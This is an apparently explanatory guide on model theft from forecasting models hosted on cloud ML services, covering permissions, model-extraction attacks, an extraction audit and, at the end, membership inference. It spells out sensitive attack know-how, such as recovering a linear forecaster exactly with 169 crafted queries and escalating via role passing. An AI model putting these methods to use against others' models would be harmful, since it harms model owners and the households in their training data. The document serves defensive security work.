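# Model theft and access control for forecasting models hosted on cloud machine-learning services

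## How a forecasting model is hosted, and the ways it can be stolen

A forecasting model is a program that predicts future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand or shop sales, from its recent values. Many organisations train such models on their own records and host them on a managed machine-learning service, a cloud product that runs the customer's model on the provider's servers. Examples include Amazon SageMaker AI, Google's Vertex AI and Azure Machine Learning. Other programs reach the model through an endpoint, a network address that accepts input data and returns the model's predictions.

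A model that took private data and long effort to build is worth stealing. A thief can copy the stored files, take over a cloud account that has access to them, or send many inputs to the endpoint and train an imitation on the forecasts it returns. Any customer can attempt the last method without breaking in, because it requires only permission to request forecasts.

### What the model computes and why it has value

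The input to a forecasting model is a lookback window: the values of $M$ variables over the past $L$ time steps. The output covers a horizon, the next $H$ steps. In its plainest form the model is a function

$$f:\ \mathbb{R}^{L\times M}\rightarrow\mathbb{R}^{H}$$

that turns $L \times M$ numbers into $H$ numbers. In DeepAR, a neural-network forecaster built into SageMaker AI, the owner fixes both lengths before training, according to AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm* (AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division). Real requests can be somewhat larger than the formula suggests. If the owner trained the model with extra series such as prices, AWS's *DeepAR Inference Formats* requires the caller to supply those series for the future steps as well as the past ones.

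Many models also return quantile forecasts, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. In an example from Google Cloud's *Get online inferences for a forecast model*, a sales model returns 4,484, 5,615 and 6,853 for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, so the seller can expect sales below 6,853 nine times in ten. With $Q$ quantiles, an answer contains $H \times Q$ numbers. DeepAR can also return the individual simulated futures behind its quantiles if the caller requests them, and for one type of model, Google's service adds weights that show how much each input column counted. These outputs help planners, but they also help anyone building an imitation of the model.

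A hypothetical electricity forecaster has an endpoint that accepts 168 hourly readings from one meter, a week of data ($L = 168$, $M = 1$), and returns 24 hourly forecasts for the next day ($H = 24$). Five customers with 2,000 meters each call it once per meter every night. That makes 10,000 calls a night, or 3.65 million calls and 87.6 million forecast values a year. Through normal use, each customer collects 730,000 matched pairs of input and output in that year. A meter's inputs on consecutive nights share 144 of their 168 readings, so an imitator would learn less from these pairs than from the same number of unrelated pairs.

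Each call here covers one meter by design, but a customer could pack many meters into one request, because the request formats of both Google and DeepAR accept several series at once. A count of requests would then understate the number of forecasts. DeepAR forecasts the series in a request one after another, typically at 0.3 to 1 second each, and times out after 60 seconds, so in practice a request can cover at most roughly 60 to 200 meters.

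Much of a model's value comes from its training data. If the owner trained the electricity forecaster on all 10,000 meters, each customer holds the history of only a fifth of them but receives forecasts that also reflect patterns in the rest. Engineered inputs, which are columns the owner computes from the raw data before training, add to the model's value. Microsoft's *Set up AutoML to train a time-series forecasting model* describes an energy-demand case in which the model receives the minimum, maximum and sum of demand over the preceding three hours, alongside weather and past demand. Anyone could compute such columns, but finding out which ones improve the forecasts takes experiments.

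Tuning is the search for a good type of model and good settings. The pipeline in Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for Forecasting* trains a separate model for each design it considers and merges the best ones. AWS's *Create an AutoML job for time-series forecasting using the API* describes how SageMaker Autopilot trains six candidate models and combines them. Because these services automate the search, a rival with the same data could repeat much of it by paying for computing time. The data is harder to replace, and for most owners it is a better guide than the tuning to how much protection a model deserves.

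Some endpoints host models that are hardly worth stealing. AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library, can deploy pretrained forecasting models on SageMaker with no training step. If the owner runs a public pretrained model unchanged, a thief could download the same model from its publisher.

### Where custom forecasting models run now

AWS stopped admitting new customers to Amazon Forecast on July 29, 2024 and plans no new features for it, according to AWS's *Use AMS SSP to provision Amazon Forecast in your AMS account*. Existing customers can still use it, and AWS has not announced a closing date. Forecast does not appear in AWS's *Services in Sunset*, which lists products with a fixed end date and includes announcements from September 29, 2026.

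AWS directs Amazon Forecast users to SageMaker Canvas, a point-and-click tool. Since mid-2024, Canvas has been able to deploy a forecasting model directly to a SageMaker endpoint (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker Canvas announces new capabilities for time series forecasting models*, 2024). DeepAR, Autopilot and outside libraries such as AutoGluon also produce models for SageMaker endpoints.

AWS's service cuts of June 30, 2026 left SageMaker's training, hosting and Canvas in place but affected two features that matter for security. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) lists Model Monitor, which checks the data passing through a deployed model, and Role Manager, which helps users write permission policies, among the features closed to new customers from July 30. A team that starts now cannot follow older guides that depend on these features.

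Vertex AI became part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, although some of Google's documentation still uses the old name. The choice of product within the platform matters more for security than the name change. Google's AutoML forecasting gives only batch predictions, meaning results for a whole file of inputs at a time. An owner who wants an endpoint has to use Tabular Workflow for Forecasting instead, according to Google Cloud's overview of forecasting.

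Automated forecasting jobs in Azure Machine Learning produce a model in MLflow format, an open packaging standard, and Azure can deploy the model to an endpoint. Databricks, a data-platform company, has a newer offering, *Forecasting (serverless) with AutoML*, which it labels a public preview. The user trains a set of forecasters, stores the best one in Databricks' catalogue and deploys it to an endpoint from a menu.

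### From training job to endpoint

Each step in hosting a model is carried out by a principal, which is a user, program or role to which the cloud service grants or refuses permissions. The steps are easiest to follow on SageMaker. In AutoGluon's *Train and Deploy a Time Series Predictor on Amazon SageMaker*, the user types little more than three commands: fit, deploy and predict. The table lists the operations in a full release. The permission names for the configuration steps come from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI API Permissions*. The job titles are typical, and one person in a small team may hold several.

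| Step | Who acts | Permission to act | What happens to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Data scientist | `sagemaker:CreateTrainingJob`, `iam:PassRole` | The training role reads the data and writes the artifact |
| Register | Data scientist or release manager | `sagemaker:CreateModelPackage` | The registry records where the artifact is |
| Define the hosted model | Deployment engineer | `sagemaker:CreateModel`, `iam:PassRole` | The hosting role gets the job of reading the artifact |
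| Open the endpoint | Deployment engineer | `sagemaker:CreateEndpointConfig`, `sagemaker:CreateEndpoint` | The container loads the artifact |
| Ask for forecasts | Customer's program | `sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint` | The customer's program touches no files |

When a data scientist starts a training job, the job runs with the permissions of an execution role rather than the data scientist's own. The data scientist needs the `iam:PassRole` permission to pass that role to the job. The role has to list, read and write files in S3, Amazon's file storage, according to the answer *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors* on AWS re:Post, AWS's public help site.

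Training produces a model artifact, the file or files that hold the model's parameters and the code needed to run it. In the AutoGluon tutorial, the artifact is a single compressed archive, `model.tar.gz`, stored in S3, and it is all that most thieves would want.

Many teams then enter the artifact in a registry, a catalogue of model versions in which a reviewer can approve one for release. This step is optional in SageMaker, but a hosted-model definition is required. AWS's *Create a Model* shows that the definition combines a container image (the packaged software that answers requests), the address of the artifact and a role that can read both. That role is the hosting identity, the cloud account or role under which the deployed model's container runs. AWS re:Post lists far fewer storage permissions for creating the definition than for training, since it needs only read access.

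AWS's *Permissions*, a guide now kept only for historical reference, divides the sequence at its natural boundaries by giving the data scientist, the notebook, the training job and the hosted model a role each. The default set-up is looser. When someone creates an execution role in the console by following AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, the console attaches a ready-made policy called `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`. AWS calls this policy's permissions "fairly broad". They cover reading, writing and deleting files in any S3 bucket (a top-level storage folder) with "sagemaker" in its name. The default bucket of Amazon's Python toolkit has such a name, so a hosting identity that needs to read one archive can end up able to read and overwrite every model the team has trained.

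### Configuration operations and prediction calls

Requesting a forecast is a prediction call. Creating, changing, exporting or deleting a model or an endpoint is a configuration operation. Google's Python library separates them the same way, with `create()`, `deploy()` and `delete()` for configuration and `predict()` for forecasts. The five electricity customers need only prediction calls. A customer who could also delete the endpoint could cut off the other four, and one who could export the model could take a copy without needing to imitate it.

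Batch jobs don't fit neatly into either category, because starting one on SageMaker is a configuration operation, `CreateTransformJob`, but the result is a file of predictions. The job bypasses the endpoint, so the endpoint's limits and logs don't cover it. AWS also doesn't list `iam:PassRole` among the permissions for it, presumably because the model already has a role. By default, a DeepAR batch job returns the mean and nine quantiles for every future step, which for the electricity model would be 240 numbers per meter instead of 24. An owner who restricts the endpoint but not `CreateTransformJob` therefore leaves a faster way to collect predictions, at least for people inside the account.

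Google's `explain()` call raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It takes the same input as `predict()` and returns how much each input column contributed to each forecast. Customers who need forecasts do not necessarily need this information.

### Three routes to theft

**Reading the files.** AutoGluon's `to_local_predictor()` function downloads the archive from S3, unpacks it and loads the model on the user's own machine. The user needs the same version of AutoGluon and read access to the archive. A thief with that access could do the same in minutes and would then have the original model, including its parameters. After the download, the thief could run the model without limit, and none of that use would appear in the owner's logs.

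Storage permissions are the main control on who can read the model file. The customer can also encrypt the file with a customer-managed key, which is held in the provider's key service under access rules the customer sets. A reader then needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. Hiding the file's address is a weak substitute. AWS warns that a user who lacks permission to view a resource's description may still find it through the Search operation, and most of SageMaker's list operations show every resource of a given type in the account.

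**Taking over an account.** A thief can start by taking over an identity rather than obtaining a file, for example through a leaked notebook password or a flaw in the container's software that lets an outsider run commands under the hosting identity. If the identity also has the right to pass roles, the thief can start a training job, give it a powerful role, and run any code with that role's permissions.

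The thief's gain depends on what the role can access. If the electricity company used the default policy and keeps its meter readings in a bucket with "sagemaker" in the name, one compromised container lets the thief copy, alter or delete the model, the company's other models and the consumption histories used to train them. The company can limit this exposure by giving each job and each hosted model its own narrow role, and by allowing only a few people to pass those roles. Encryption gives little protection if the stolen identity has permission to use the key.

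Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries, without access to its files. The thief collects inputs and the model's forecasts for them, then trains a substitute model to reproduce those forecasts. The substitute's quality is measured by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original's, whether or not the original is right. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats extraction as one of the main classes of attack on machine-learning systems and describes it as replication through a limited number of queries.

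A substitute model only approximates the original, and it may do badly on inputs unlike those the thief sent. It contains neither the original's parameters nor its training records, but it can help an attacker make further attacks. Wang and Luan cite earlier work in which extraction made it possible to recover training data and to construct inputs that mislead the original. An attacker may also be able to use the endpoint's answers for membership inference, which means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given record or person was in its training data.

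File permissions and encryption don't prevent extraction, because the caller has permission to make every query. The owner can set a query budget (a limit on the number of calls a caller may make in a given period), return less detailed forecasts and watch the logs for odd patterns, but none of these measures stops a patient customer. The electricity company's contract entitles each customer to 730,000 forecasts a year, so a query budget can only prevent a customer from collecting more than that.

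Attacks in the research literature show that a method works under the researchers' conditions, but not how often hosted forecasting models are stolen in practice. Without that rate, an owner has to rank the routes by how much each requires of the thief and what it yields. On that basis, protecting the files and accounts comes first, because a single excessive permission can give away a perfect copy, and the owner can usually remove it without affecting any customer. Restricting queries also affects honest callers, so how strict the limits should be depends on how few queries a thief needs to make a good copy of the particular model.

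## Measuring how easily queries can copy a forecasting model

The owner of a linear model can calculate how many queries a thief needs to copy it, but the owner of a more complicated model has to run the attack and check how good the substitute model is.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The accuracy of a substitute is how close its forecasts come to what later happens, whereas fidelity compares them with the original's forecasts. For $N$ test windows $x_i$ with true outcomes $y_i$, an original $f$ and a substitute $\hat f$, the owner can express both as a root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better:

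$$E_{\text{acc}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat f(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2}\qquad E_{\text{fid}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) define the same two measures for image classifiers: the share of the copy's labels that match the true labels, and the share that match the original model's labels. They point out that other tasks need their own measures of error.

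Suppose the electricity model overestimates demand on every public holiday. A copy with perfect fidelity would make the same mistake, and correcting it would make the copy more accurate but less faithful. A competitor who wants to sell forecasts needs accuracy and would prefer the corrected copy. Someone preparing further attacks needs fidelity, because a weakness found in the copy is useful only if the original has it too.

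According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Jagielski and colleagues (2020) distinguished accuracy extraction, in which the copy matches the original on natural inputs, from fidelity extraction, in which it also matches on deliberately misleading inputs. The choice of test inputs affects the measured agreement. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a small neural network that sorted census records into five classes. After 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of ordinary test records but on only 94.32% of inputs drawn at random. After 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%.

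*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that substitutes for classifiers learn the original's correct answers more reliably than its wrong ones, so a more accurate original is easier to copy faithfully. If the same holds for forecasts, the competitor would have an easier job than the attacker who wants to know exactly where the original fails.

### The linear case

A linear autoregression forecasts each future step as a weighted sum of past values plus a constant. With $M$ variables and a lookback window of $L$ steps, the forecast for step $h$ is

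$$f_h(x)=b_h+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{h,l,m}\,x_{l,m}$$

Each future step has $ML$ weights and one constant, so it has $ML+1$ unknowns. Each query gives one equation for every future step. After $ML+1$ queries, the thief can write all the equations as $XC=Y$, where each row of $X$ contains a 1 followed by one window, each row of $Y$ contains the matching answer, and $C$ contains the unknown coefficients. If the queries are independent, meaning that $X$ has an inverse, the thief can recover the model exactly by computing $C=X^{-1}Y$.

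The simplest set of queries needs no matrix inversion. A window of zeros returns the constants $b_h$. A window with a 1 in a single position and zeros elsewhere returns, for each future step $h$, $b_h$ plus the weight on that position, and subtracting $b_h$ gives the weight. The electricity model has $L=168$ and $M=1$, so 169 queries recover all $24\times169=4{,}056$ coefficients. One customer makes almost twelve times that many calls every night.

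A window with 167 zeros is easy to spot in a log, but the thief can instead use any 169 independent windows of genuine readings. But household demand follows similar daily patterns, so real windows resemble one another and $X$ is close to having no inverse. Small rounding errors in the answers then become large errors in the coefficients. The thief can compensate by sending several thousand real windows and fitting the coefficients by least squares, which still takes only a few nights.

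*An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) reports that Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear models perform about as well as complex transformers, the neural-network design behind large language models, and sometimes better. An owner who deploys a linear model has to assume that any customer could copy it exactly within a day.

### What breaks the derivation

**Per-window normalisation.** Many forecasters rescale each window before forecasting, because demand in January and demand in July have different levels and spreads. *Lightweight and Data-Efficient MultivariateTime Series Forecasting using Residual-Stacked Gaussian (RS-GLinear) Architecture* (2025) describes the usual method, reversible instance normalisation, which normalises the input and then restores the removed level and spread in the output. If a window has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,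 a linear model wrapped in this way computes

$$f_h(x)=\mu+\sigma\left(\sum_{l}w_{h,l}\,\frac{x_l-\mu}{\sigma}+b_h\right)=\mu+\sum_{l}w_{h,l}\,(x_l-\mu)+\sigma\,b_h$$

The standard deviation is not a weighted sum of the inputs, so the function is no longer affine. A thief who ignores this gets coefficients that fit the 169 queries but fail on the next real window. The thief can fix this by calculating $\sigma$ for every window and treating it as one more input. Each future step then has 168 weights and one coefficient for $\sigma$, so 169 suitably varied queries are again enough.

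The thief does not need to know about the normalisation in advance. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying several guesses about the model on the same set of answers and keeping the one that best predicts held-back answers, which requires no further queries. They also note that applying the same rescaling to every input does not affect the attack, because the rescaling merges into the weights.

**Inputs that the server adds.** Suppose the electricity endpoint looks up a temperature forecast and adds it to each request. In a linear model, the temperature contributes the same amount to all queries sent for one place in the same hour, so it merges into the constant. The thief recovers the weights correctly, but the constant is right only for that night. The thief can also work out the effect of temperature by repeating the zero window on other nights and comparing the constant with published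 weather forecasts. A lookup that differs from meter to meter is more of an obstacle because the queries no longer share the same unknowns, so the thief would have to send all of them under one meter's identity.

Columns that the server calculates from the window can make a model harder to copy if they are not linear. In Microsoft's energy-demand case, the sum of the last three hours is linear and merges into the weights, but the minimum and maximum are not, so they break the linear equations used to copy the model. Tramèr and colleagues met a similar problem on Amazon's service, which sorted numeric inputs into bins before applying the model. They found the edges of the bins by changing one input in small steps and recording where the answer jumped. They needed extra queries to do this, but could still copy the model.

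**Non-linearity.** Neural networks made of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, are piecewise linear. Within a region of inputs where the same units are active, the network is an affine function that 169 queries close together would recover. That function is wrong outside the region, and a network can have a vast number of regions.

Parameter-recovery attacks use the borders between regions. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, show that when one unit switches on or off, the matrix of slopes changes by

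$$\Delta=c\,r^{\top}$$

where $r$ gives the direction of the unit's input weights and $c$ shows how each output responds. Every output supplies a separate noisy measurement of the same $r$. By combining the measurements, the researchers estimated the weights more accurately from the same queries, especially at 32-bit precision. A forecaster that returns 24 values per call offers 24 such measurements, whereas earlier attacks of this kind used a single output.

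Researchers quickly extended parameter-recovery attacks to more types of network in 2026. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) recovered the parameters of networks with up to three recurrent layers, which process a series step by step. In a further experiment, they extended the input from 20 steps to 1,024. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) found that replacing ReLU with smooth functions does not protect a network, and Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) attacked multi-head attention, the central component of transformers.

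All this work depends on precise answers to carefully chosen inputs. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), which recovered much deeper networks than earlier attacks, identifies floating-point imprecision as the main remaining limit on its complete attack. DeepAR computes its quantiles from random simulated futures, which adds sampling error that would disrupt methods based on tiny differences. For most neural forecasters, the more likely threat is an imitation trained on ordinary windows, which the owner can test for directly.

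### Query counts for simple classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues published the first widely known figures for attacks on cloud services. They trained models in their own accounts on BigML and on an Amazon service that preceded SageMaker, then attacked them through the ordinary prediction interface. Every copy in the table matched its original on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model and data | Queries | Time |
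|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

A logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability. Amazon's service returned the probabilities, so the researchers could reverse the conversion and solve for the weights much as in the linear case. The digits model had 64 inputs and ten classes, so it had $10\times(64+1)=650$ unknowns, and the attack used one query for each. At Amazon's prices, the digits attack cost about 7 cents and the census attack 15 cents. A linear forecaster is slightly easier to copy because its outputs need no conversion.

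A decision tree asks a series of questions about the input, such as whether last night's reading was above 2 kWh, and returns the value stored at the leaf where the questions end. Equation solving fails here because the answer changes in jumps. The researchers used each answer as a label for the leaf that produced it:

1. Send a random input and record the answer.
2. Change one input value to the ends of its range and see whether the answer changes. If it does, search between the two by repeated halving until the threshold is found.
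3. Do the same for every other input value. The thresholds together describe the path to this leaf.
4. Each new answer reveals another leaf. Repeat from there until no new leaves appear.

The method works best when every leaf has a different answer. Classification trees often repeat answers, but trees that predict numbers rarely do. A tree that predicted the price of Bitcoin had 155 leaves with 155 distinct answers, and the researchers recovered it completely with 31,956 queries.

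A faster version of the attack needed only 7,390 queries. BigML accepted queries with missing values and returned the result from the point where the tree could go no further, so the researchers could uncover the tree from the top down. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that a service can block this method by refusing incomplete queries. For the Bitcoin tree, the attack would then have needed about four times as many queries.

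These counts do not apply directly to a forecasting endpoint. The method has to test each input at each leaf, and the electricity model has 168 inputs, while the Bitcoin tree had seven. Production forecasters also tend to add up the outputs of a hundred or more trees, so one answer no longer identifies one leaf. The method in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) recovers such collections exactly, but it only works on services that return counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change in the input that would alter the result. Forecasting endpoints do not normally offer them.

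### A copy of an air-quality forecaster

A thief who cannot recover a model exactly trains a substitute. Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) tried this on a forecasting model in *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, using public hourly air-quality measurements from 2004 and 2005. The original model was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory for earlier steps. It took 72 hours of six variables (temperature, humidity and four pollutant readings) and predicted all six for the 73rd hour. If the model had been linear, a thief could have copied it with $72\times6+1=433$ queries.

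The researchers trained the original model on ten months of data from 2004 and tested it on data from 2005. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, where 1 is perfect. The original reached 0.899, and a copy made with only three months of data reached 0.872.

They trained the copy in two rounds of 10,000 steps. The first used the thief's own three months of records and made no use of the original. The second brought in the original's forecasts through a teacher-bounded loss, a penalty that depends on whether the copy already does better than the original. If $y$ is the true value, $R_t$ the original's forecast and $R_s$ the copy's, then

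$$L_b=\begin{cases}\lVert R_s-y\rVert_2^2 & \text{if } \lVert R_s-y\rVert_2^2+m>\lVert R_t-y\rVert_2^2\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the full loss is $L_{\text{reg}}=L_{s1}(R_s,y)+v\,L_b$. The term $L_{s1}$ is an ordinary measure of the copy's error that gives less weight to extreme misses, $v$ sets the weight of the added penalty, and $m$ is a margin. The copy pays the added penalty until it beats the original by more than $m$.

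The headline comparison, between the thief's three months of training data and the original model's ten, makes the attack look stronger than it was. The three months were part of the original's training data, and a model trained on them alone would already forecast reasonably well. The queries' contribution is the improvement over that model. Takemura and colleagues found an improvement in most cases, but not when the thief held data from July to September, because the first round of training failed on those months and the original's answers could not make up for it.

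The loss also raises doubt about how much the copy learns from the original. The original's forecast $R_t$ appears only in the condition, and both terms pull the copy toward the true value. The method therefore trains the copy to be accurate and never to reproduce the original's mistakes. When $m$ is large, the condition is always met and $R_t$ has no influence. Takemura and colleagues report that values of $m$ above 10 made no further difference, and that the best copies, with $R^2$ above 0.85, did not depend on $m$. So in the successful runs the original's answers may have added little, and part of the gain may have come from the second round of training and the new loss.

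### How forecasting differs from classification

A thief who copies an image classifier usually has unlabelled pictures and needs the original model to label them. For a forecasting model, the thief can get the true values free of charge by waiting, because the customer's own meters will have recorded them for all 24 hours by the next night. The endpoint's forecasts are worth stealing only for the information they add to these values, and they can add several kinds.

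A thief can fit a model with far fewer answers from the endpoint than real outcomes, partly because the answers contain no noise. A real outcome equals the predictable part of demand plus random variation, such as someone deciding to run the oven. Fitting a linear model with $p$ coefficients to $n$ independent outcomes adds roughly $p/n$ times the variance of that random variation to the squared forecasting error. With 169 coefficients, the thief needs about 16,900 outcomes to keep that addition below 1% of the variance, but only 169 answers from the endpoint to fit the model.

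A thief with few meters gains far more from the endpoint than one with many. At one window per meter per night, a customer with 2,000 meters collects 16,900 windows in nine nights, or somewhat longer in practice because the windows resemble one another. A caller with a single meter would need 46 years.

The endpoint also returns forecasts for windows that never occurred, such as a heatwave in February, whereas outcomes exist only for real events. Its forecasts reflect the other customers' meters too. It can also return quantile forecasts, which cannot be read directly from outcomes. For example, a single outcome shows only whether demand stayed below the 90% quantile that night, not the value of that quantile.

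Each answer also contains many numbers, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that real-valued predictions carry more information per query than class labels. The 24 hourly forecasts in one answer still help an attacker less than 24 separate queries would. In a linear model, each hour has its own set of coefficients, so each set still needs its 169 equations. In a neural network, the outputs share most of their layers, so all 24 values help determine the same parameters.

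A thief can also feed a model's forecasts back to it as inputs. Takemura and colleagues suggest that a thief with data for April to June could request a forecast for July 1, append it to the series and request the next one, building an artificial record of months the thief never observed. They did not test the idea, and errors would presumably accumulate with each step.

### Recent evidence on forecasting models

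Few researchers have measured extraction of forecasting models. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and found that 47 dealt with image classifiers, while the rest were spread across other tasks. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) mentions equation-solving attacks from 2019 on support vector regression, another method for predicting numbers, but says that the number of queries needed for a complete extraction is still unknown for many kinds of model. Security research on power grids tends to assume that attackers have query access. For example, *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) assumes an attacker who can query a cloud-hosted load forecaster without knowing anything about its design.

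Better evidence comes from distillation, a standard method in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". Oliynyk and colleagues observe that a thief could use any form of distillation that needs only the teacher's outputs and trains the student afterwards. *When to Trust, How to Distill* (2026) distils time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones. The teachers process each dataset once. The student has 301,476 parameters, takes up 1.15 MB and produces a forecast in 0.754 milliseconds on an ordinary processor without calling the teachers again.

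A copy of a large forecaster can therefore be small and take little compute to run. The experiment doesn't show how few queries would have been enough, because the researchers controlled the teachers and had no limit on queries. The student also learned from true outcomes. Other methods need access that a caller lacks. According to *T2ST* (2026), DistilTS aligns the student with the teacher's internal representations, which an endpoint does not return.

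The incentive to copy will grow if foundation models become paid services. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect that some will be sold as closed interfaces. In *Learning the Context of Errors*, they propose a way for customers to improve such a model without seeing inside it, by learning to predict its errors from its inputs and outputs and then correcting its forecasts. A competitor could use the same inputs and outputs to correct a stolen copy.

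### An extraction audit

The owner of a neural forecaster has to measure how easily queries can copy it, because neither theory nor published experiments can provide a figure for a particular model. The test should run on a private copy of the endpoint so that it does not slow down customers' queries.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats attacks with data similar to the original's training data as the most straightforward, and every genuine customer has such data. The electricity company could give its test thief the history of one customer's 2,000 meters. It should also test a weaker thief that has only a handful of meters or public data. The final test windows must come after the training data of both the original and the copy, or the original will seem more accurate than it is. Testing the copy separately on the thief's own meters and on the other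 8,000 shows whether it has picked up patterns from other customers.

Some thieves want only part of the model, such as its forecasts for factories. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which, with the same number of queries, a copy of a few classes scored higher than a copy of all classes. An average over all meters could hide a near-perfect copy of the forecasts for the most valuable ones, so the owner should report results by customer group.

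The natural query budgets for the audit are the numbers of forecasts a customer may request in a night, a month and a year, which are 2,000, 60,000 and 730,000 in the electricity case. Most of the image attacks in Oliynyk and colleagues' review used fewer than 50,000 queries, though attacks without any real data often needed millions. The audit should count forecasts rather than requests, and include forecasts that the thief uses only to check the copy. It should also compare ordinary nightly windows with windows chosen to be informative, such as those on which several draft copies disagree.

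The substitute should be trained alongside a no-query baseline, which is the best model the thief could build from the same records without calling the endpoint. Both need the same choice of model types, number of training steps and starting point. If the thief may start the substitute from a public pretrained forecaster, the baseline should have that option too. A third model, trained on the endpoint's answers without the true outcomes, shows how useful the answers are by themselves. Each model should be trained several times from different random starting values, since differences between runs can exceed the effect of the queries.

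The baseline is itself a threat. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who trains a substitute load forecaster on historical data alone. False temperature values designed using that substitute also misled the true model. No restriction on the endpoint would have prevented this, because the attacker never queried the true model.

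**Compare.** For a competitor, the result that matters is how much of the original's advantage the queries transferred. If $E_0$ is the baseline's error against true outcomes, $E_q$ the substitute's after $q$ queries and $E_f$ the original's, that share is

$$G(q)=\frac{E_0-E_q}{E_0-E_f}$$

Suppose the baseline has an error of 0.50 kWh, the original model 0.40 kWh, and a substitute trained on a month of answers 0.43 kWh. The substitute has gained 70% of the original's advantage over the baseline. If the baseline error $E_0$ is close to the original's error $E_f$, the ratio means little, because the thief could do almost as well without the endpoint.

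To assess the risk from someone preparing further attacks, the owner should compare $E_{\text{fid}}$ for the substitute and the baseline on both ordinary and unusual windows. The baseline will also largely agree with the original, since both approximate the same demand, and even a rule that repeats last week's values would agree with it fairly well. A high fidelity score for the substitute therefore proves nothing without the baseline's score for comparison.

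Commercial tools automate part of this work but can leave out the comparison. AIShield, a security product from Bosch, tests forecasting models only for extraction, according to its *Time Series Forecasting*, and can do so through a model's interface without the model file. The example settings in AIShield's *Times Series Forecasting* use 10,000 queries and windows of 100 steps with six variables.

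AIShield's sample report, *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), shows that a copy can trigger a "critical" alert even when it forecasts much less accurately than the original. The tool sent 50,000 queries, trained a copy with LightGBM, a common tree-based method, and measured an RMSE of 0.044 between the copy's predictions and the original's. It issued the alert and recommended a defence. Against the true values, however, the copy's error was 0.05 and the original's 0.01, so a competitor would have a forecaster with roughly five times the error. The report also includes no baseline for a model trained only on the competitor's own data, so it doesn't show whether the queries helped.

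The owner should plot $G(q)$, the share of the model's advantage transferred to the substitute, against the number of queries. If one night's calls already transfer most of the advantage, no query budget that honest customers could accept will protect the model, and the owner has to consider giving less detailed answers or relying on contracts. If the share rises only after several months of normal use, a query budget can delay a copy considerably. If it stays low even after 730,000 forecasts, extraction is a minor risk for that model, and the owner's effort is better spent securing its files and accounts. The owner should repeat the audit after changing the model type or answer format, and should delete the substitute afterwards or guard it as closely as the original.

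## Testing what queries reveal about training data and weak points

A caller can misuse an endpoint without training a substitute model. The answers may reveal whose data trained the original model, and repeated queries may uncover small input changes that ruin the forecast. The extraction audit covers neither risk, but the owner can test for both on the same private copy of the endpoint.

### Inferring who was in the training data

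Membership inference does the most harm when a household's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. The company trained its electricity forecaster on data from all 10,000 meters, so an attacker who confirms that a household's data was included learns only that the household is a customer. If the company trained a separate model on homes with dialysis machines, the same finding would reveal an illness. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can also use membership inference as one step in reconstructing the training data.

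A model tends to forecast its training data more accurately than new data. A small error is weak evidence by itself that a household was in the training data, because some households are easy to forecast either way. The attacker therefore trains shadow models, which are built like the target but on data the attacker has chosen. Unlike a substitute model, a shadow model learns from true outcomes rather than from the endpoint's answers. About half of the shadow models are trained with the household's data and the rest without it, so the attacker can see how much including it changes the error.

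A record is one lookback window $x$ together with the values $y$ that followed it. The attacker measures the target's error $s$ on the record, then fits one normal distribution to the errors of the shadow models that trained on the record and another to the errors of those that did not. The likelihood-ratio score compares how well the two distributions explain the target's error:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{p(s\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(s\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

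Suppose the shadow models trained on a household's record have an average error of 0.36 kWh, the others average 0.40 kWh, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.04 kWh. If the target model's error is 0.37 kWh, the score is about 1.28, which is only slight evidence that the record was in its training data.

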